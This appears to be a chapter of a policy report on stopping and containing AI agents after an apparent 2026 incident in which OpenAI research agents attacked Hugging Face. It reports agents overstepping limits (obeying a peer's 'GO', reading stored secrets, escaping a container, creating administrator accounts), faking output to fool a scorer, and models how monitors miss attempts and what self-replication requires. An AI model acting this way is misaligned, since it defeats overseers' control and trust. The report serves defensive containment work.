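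Personal agents may spread instructions less readily than OpenAI's did, because OpenAI had trained its research model to cooperate and the agents on the board had similar problems to solve. An assistant that books a training session gains nothing from a stranger's project. Email also passes through a few large providers, which could delete copies of a known message as they already do with spam. However, the assistant in OpenAI's email example copied the text without any shared goal, and filters that look for exact copies would miss a message that each agent rewords.

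To answer Green properly, a company would have to show that R stays below one where its agents work. It could plant a harmless instruction among test accounts and count how many agents adopt it and pass it on. If each agent has 20 readers, the adoption rate has to stay below 5%. By the rule of three, about 60 independent readings with no adoptions would show this with 95% confidence. But the result would hold only for that instruction, and an attacker would look for one that spreads more easily.

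*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that no patch can remove the weakness that agent worms exploit, because it is the same ability to follow instructions that makes agents useful. It may be true that no patch can stop agents from following planted instructions, but ordinary software can limit how many readers a message reaches. For example, an assistant could be allowed to reply only to the person who wrote to it, and need its owner's approval to add anyone else. Its replies would mostly go to people who already have the planted text, so the text would gain few new readers. This restriction would also make the assistant slower at arranging a meeting for ten people.

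Lampson's rule was that the customer, not the confined program, must decide what goes into legitimate channels. For a personal assistant, this means the owner chooses the recipients and the purpose before the assistant reads any outside text. Cross reports similar advice from outside commentators, who want companies to limit which agents have tools for writing and what those tools can send out.

### Distrust and signed messages

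Agents also need to be less likely to obey each other. OpenAI describes an agent that was going to run code on Hugging Face's systems but recognised that it shouldn't and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took this as authorisation and continued.

OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their task even when a peer is persuasive. This should make agents less likely to adopt such instructions, but it can't guarantee that they will refuse. The training could also go too far, since an agent that ignores its peers may miss a correct warning that it is about to delete the wrong file.

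Authentication helps establish who an agent is dealing with. Each instance has a secret key, which the operator keeps outside the sandbox. A separate service uses the key to sign each message, together with the recipient, the task and the time. The recipient's harness checks the signature before the model sees the message, and rejects the message if it is altered, addressed to another recipient or too old. Ordinary software should make this check, because a model can omit it, as at least one of OpenAI's agents did.

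Signatures block messages from unknown senders and let the operator trace an instruction back to the first agent that sent it. They can also limit how far an instruction spreads by reducing the number of readers. If the harness accepts messages only from instances on the same task, and this cuts the average number of readers from 20 to 3, R falls from 1.2 to 0.18 at an adoption rate of 6%.

But a valid signature proves only which instance sent a message. If planted text has taken over an instance, its messages still carry valid signatures. An honest instance can also pass on a stranger's text, as an assistant does when it summarises a malicious email. And a genuine instance may request something it has no authority to request. Signatures would not have prevented the "GO" incident, because the message came from a fellow agent.

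*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* recommends treating messages from peers as data and tagging them. Ten of the 15 trading systems it examined pass free text between agents. A tag could record that a summary is based on a stranger's email. The harness would have to keep that tag when another agent shortens or translates the summary, or the text would look more trustworthy each time an agent passed it on.

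Even with tags, the model still decides what to do unless something else enforces the limit. A message may inform an agent but should never expand its permissions. If a payment system lets a support agent refund at most $100 per order, another agent's signed, urgent request for a $5,000 refund will fail even if the support agent believes it.

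## How can many instances be stopped, and stray copies recalled?

When limits on an agent's permissions and messages fail, the operator has to stop the agent and any other instances doing the same thing. In July 2026 this took OpenAI ten days. Its monitoring tool raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs that afternoon. By 23 July they believed they had shut down the whole family of research models behind the attack on Hugging Face. On 29 July they found a saved version they had missed.

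### What a stop requires

Monitoring AI agents is mostly ordinary security work. Staff collect records of what the agents do, look for activity that doesn't belong, and intervene.

Agents must not be able to alter the records. The harness can send a record of each action to a separate machine that accepts new entries but lets nobody change old ones. That machine's passwords also need protection. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. Depending on what such credentials allow, an intruder might use them to switch off a sensor or send it false data. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes another weakness, which METR and Redwood Research found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring.

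Staff also need to trace each action to the instance that took it. Otherwise they have to guess which instance to stop, or stop every instance that shares its credential.

Some alarms are triggered by unusual traffic or unexpected administrator rights. Others use decoys. For example, an operator can leave a fake password where no legitimate task would need it, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. OpenAI is adding similar decoys, along with programs that regularly test whether its alarms still work.

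An alarm is of little use unless someone has the authority to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders understood what the agents were doing, but the on-call staff let the run continue. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is also building tools to halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task, so responders don't have to find each instance separately.

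Stopping agents requires both ending their runs and cleaning up anything they leave behind. OpenAI revoked agents' credentials on 5 July, but the 19 July agents made new ones with key material that earlier agents had left. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 folders in the package store that agents had used for messages.

### How many instances should one alarm stop?

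Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier succeeds with a chance of 1%, and the monitor notices each attempt with a chance of 5%, whether or not it succeeds. Every attempt then has one of three results:

- The monitor raises an alarm (5%).
- The attempt succeeds and nobody notices (1% × 95% = 0.95%).
- The attempt fails and nobody notices (94.05%).

If the first alarm immediately stops every instance, the agents can keep trying only until it sounds. The chance that an unnoticed success comes before the alarm is

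0.95 / (0.95 + 5) ≈ 16%.

This ceiling holds for any number of instances, because adding instances makes both the first alarm and the first success come sooner. If an alarm stops only the instance that caused it, the others keep running and the risk keeps growing.

| Instances, with one attempt each | Unnoticed success if an alarm stops one instance | Unnoticed success if the first alarm stops all |
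|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 62% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 16% |

A monitor that misses 19 out of 20 attempts can therefore still protect a large fleet fairly well, provided one alarm is enough to stop everything. If the monitor detected 20% of attempts instead of 5%, the ceiling would fall to about 4%.

The operator has to fix the problem before restarting. If it just restarts the fleet after each alarm, every restart brings another 16% risk of an unnoticed success, and after four rounds the chance of at least one is about 50%.

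The example also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which is doubtful when all the instances have the same weights and tend to try the same things. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agents have settled on a method the monitor can't detect, and that it otherwise detects 6.25% of attempts. The average detection rate is still 5%, but the chance of an undetected success in a large fleet rises to about 30%. An exploit that hides hundreds of actions is dangerous because no number of further attempts would trigger an alarm.

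### False alarms and smaller stops

An operator can't halt a whole fleet every time a monitor blocks an action. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked over 21,000 actions in August 2026, about one every two minutes. If each block had stopped all 30,000 agents for half an hour, the agents would have done almost no work.

A compromise is to stop only the instances that share a task, a model or a service with the one that caused the alarm. Suppose 1,000 instances work in five groups of 200, and an alarm in one group stops only that group. Each group has a 16% chance of an unnoticed success, so the chance of at least one across all five is about 58%. This is much better than stopping single instances but much worse than stopping the whole fleet.

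How many instances to stop depends on what set off the alarm. If one agent runs a clumsy command in its own folder, the operator need only stop that agent. If an agent has taken over a package store, every instance that can reach the store may be affected, and the operator should stop them all. Freezing instances and saving their state loses less work than ending their runs, because staff can resume them if the alarm turns out to be false.

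### What a delay costs

The 16% ceiling also assumes that the agents are stopped immediately after the first alarm. If they make *d* more attempts before they are stopped, the chance of at least one unnoticed success becomes 1 − 0.84 × 0.9905ᵈ. The table assumes that each instance makes one attempt every ten hours on average.

| Delay after the first alarm | 1,000 instances | 10,000 instances |
|---|---|---|
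| None | 16% | 16% |
| 5 minutes | 22% | 62% |
| 30 minutes | 48% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 68% | 99.99% |

If there is any delay in stopping a fleet, the risk depends on how many instances it has. An operator that runs ten times as many instances has to stop them ten times as fast to keep the risk the same. People can't read an alarm ten times faster, so a growing fleet eventually needs software that can stop it without waiting for them.

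OpenAI's response on 19 July shows how much can happen during a delay. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC, five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read the 956 secrets, broke out of a container to take control of the computer it ran on, and created another administrator account.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI announced new rules in August. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and refer anything suspicious to more thorough automated reviewers. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Alerts suggesting that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams at any hour. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

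This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had decided to stop it. But even if everybody met the targets, an agent could still work for about an hour after the system first detected its activity. In the example above, an hour's delay gave 1,000 instances a 68% chance of an unnoticed success. OpenAI is also working on infrastructure that would end an evaluation automatically if staff don't respond quickly, which should matter most at night.

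OpenAI says the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though this varies widely. For a fleet of 30,000 instances, that is equivalent to running about 6,000 more. In August the requirement covered training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. By 18 November it was broader, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company monitors every internal deployment that uses tools.

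OpenAI also quarantined the research model. It moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* adds that researchers no longer have access to the model, and that OpenAI reviewed other paused workloads individually before letting them resume. The version that staff missed until 29 July had little traffic, so a search for busy systems could easily have overlooked it. An operator needs to inventory every copy before an incident, because a search during the incident will mainly find the copies that attract attention.

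At the end of August, Anthropic also announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its internal monitor checks each action before it takes effect, which avoids the delay in OpenAI's 30-minute rule. But blocking one action doesn't stop the agent that proposed it or other instances that might try the same thing, so serious blocks would also have to trigger a wider stop.

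### Two training pauses

In its first pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that on 18 August the company was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It was also rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

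The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected that it would have to pause again as other problems emerged.

OpenAI resumed training after that pause on 1 October, without internet access, but did not describe the restart in detail until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, so it must have started around 20 September, about five days before the public heard of it.

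Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate across the barriers between tasks. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also reports escapes from virtual machines that the company had already strengthened. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

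OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a persistent agent might still find a route that is harder to exploit. OpenAI also told METR and Redwood Research that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities from their review that affected its production safeguards. The two organisations had not verified the fixes by late October.

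OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The proposal is based on the safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that industries such as aviation and nuclear power use to show that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that such documents can yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries. By November, it required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release.

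A pause at one company also leaves agents at other companies running. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree to a common limit on model capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that no such agreement is in force. Developers would first have to agree how to measure capability. One measure Pachocki suggests is how well a model predicts text, but each company tests on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing that score.

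### What an agent needs to copy itself

All these measures apply to agents running on computers their operator controls. A copy running elsewhere may have been stolen, released publicly or made by an agent copying itself.

An agent can copy its harness and instructions without copying its weights. The new copy must still send its text to the company that runs the model, which can cut it off by closing the account. To run without the company, the agent needs the weights, powerful computers, money to pay for them, and a way to avoid being noticed.

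The hardware alone is a serious obstacle for stray copies of the largest models. The 1,000-gigabyte model from the bandwidth example would need eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost $576 a day, or about $17,000 a month. A copy that can't earn this money has to steal computing power or find somebody to pay for it. Smaller models need much less hardware, and some run on a single ordinary computer.

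*RepliBench* (2025), a benchmark from AISI, tests the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself. Its 86 tasks in 20 families cover obtaining money and other resources, getting model weights out, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it running. In 15 of the 20 families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had more than a 50% chance of solving a task at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine families. The models could rent computers from cloud companies and copy weights out past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to build a deployment that would last. AISI concluded that none of them posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

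AISI reported in late 2025 that the best models' success rate on component tasks of self-replication had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60%. These rates are for individual tasks. If an agent had to pass four stages to escape and survive, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed about 13% of the time. Ten attempts at a task are also riskier for the agent outside a test. If a monitor notices 5% of attempts, ten attempts raise an alarm about 40% of the time.

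However, 2026 models are better at several of these skills. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents ran programs on outsiders' computers and stored files in somebody else's account. They did this because of a test, so the attack is weak evidence that agents would try to copy themselves, but stronger evidence that some could find and use computers nobody had given them.

### Weights that nobody can recall

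A developer that publishes a model's weights can later remove the download page or change the licence for new users, but neither step affects the copies people already have. Those people can still run, retrain and share their copies, and the developer may never learn how many exist.

Stolen weights are just as hard to recall, although the law helps more. A court can order a company to delete them, and the police can seize a server, but neither can prove that nobody kept another copy. The owner can only hope that the thief's version becomes obsolete, which may take months or years.

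Some users prefer open weights because nobody can withdraw the model they rely on or decide which requests it should refuse. Hugging Face depended on this independence when it investigated the July attack. It may well be worth the loss of control when a model can do little serious damage. If the model can break out of well-built sandboxes, the developer has to decide whether the trade-off is acceptable before release, since it can't undo the release afterwards.

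Companies that rent out computers could make stray copies harder to run. They could check customers' identities before renting out large groups of AI chips, investigate accounts that suddenly use far more computing power, and keep a contact on duty who can suspend an account when a developer reports a theft. Identity checks were an obstacle for the agents in *RepliBench*, but they are less effective against an agent that takes over the account of a customer who has already passed the check.

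Providers normally don't inspect what their customers run, for good privacy reasons. Confidential computing makes inspection harder still, because it would hide a stolen copy even from the provider's staff. The provider would still see who pays, how many chips the account uses and how much data moves in and out. That may be enough to recognise a large, sudden operation, but not a small model running on one machine or any model on the thief's own hardware.

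### Duties to report

Outsiders can cancel stolen credentials or look for stray copies only if they know about an incident. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing its records after July. The law also requires some reports to governments.

| Place | Deadline for a first report | What counts |
|---|---|---|
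| European Union | Two to 15 days under the voluntary Code of Practice, depending on the harm | Serious incidents, including major cybersecurity breaches and a model that copies out its own weights (five days) |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Critical safety incidents, with definitions close to California's |

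The attack on Hugging Face was one of the most serious AI incidents so far, but it injured nobody. Under California's law, it would therefore probably have had to be reported only if the agents had used deception to defeat OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did fake some output, but apparently to fool an automatic scorer, so it is doubtful that the law required a report.

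The European deadline for a cybersecurity breach fits better. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. However, the EU's duties apply to models on the European market, which would include a public model such as GPT-5.6 Sol but perhaps not the internal research model that did most of the damage.

A reporting deadline also starts only when the company knows or has reason to believe that an incident occurred, so it can't speed up reports of incidents nobody has noticed. A company that searches its records less carefully will have less to report. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring companies to keep and search their logs.

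California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has yet tested the state's allegations.

### The case for independent investigation

A company that reports its own incident chooses which records to examine and which explanation to believe. METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of the most serious cases, or at least to review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the questions they should answer: whether instances colluded, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the company's planned repairs would remove the cause.

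For a full investigation, METR asks for complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data, and the ability to run the models involved. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing a narrower investigation first. The six-day investigation at OpenAI was roughly of this narrower kind, but the investigators had no access to the quarantined research model.

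Quarantining a dangerous model can therefore make it harder to understand, and deleting its weights would make that difficulty permanent. It would be better to keep one encrypted copy and let investigators run it on a computer with no outside connection, provided several people approve each session.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine the company's monitoring and alignment during its largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

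In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.
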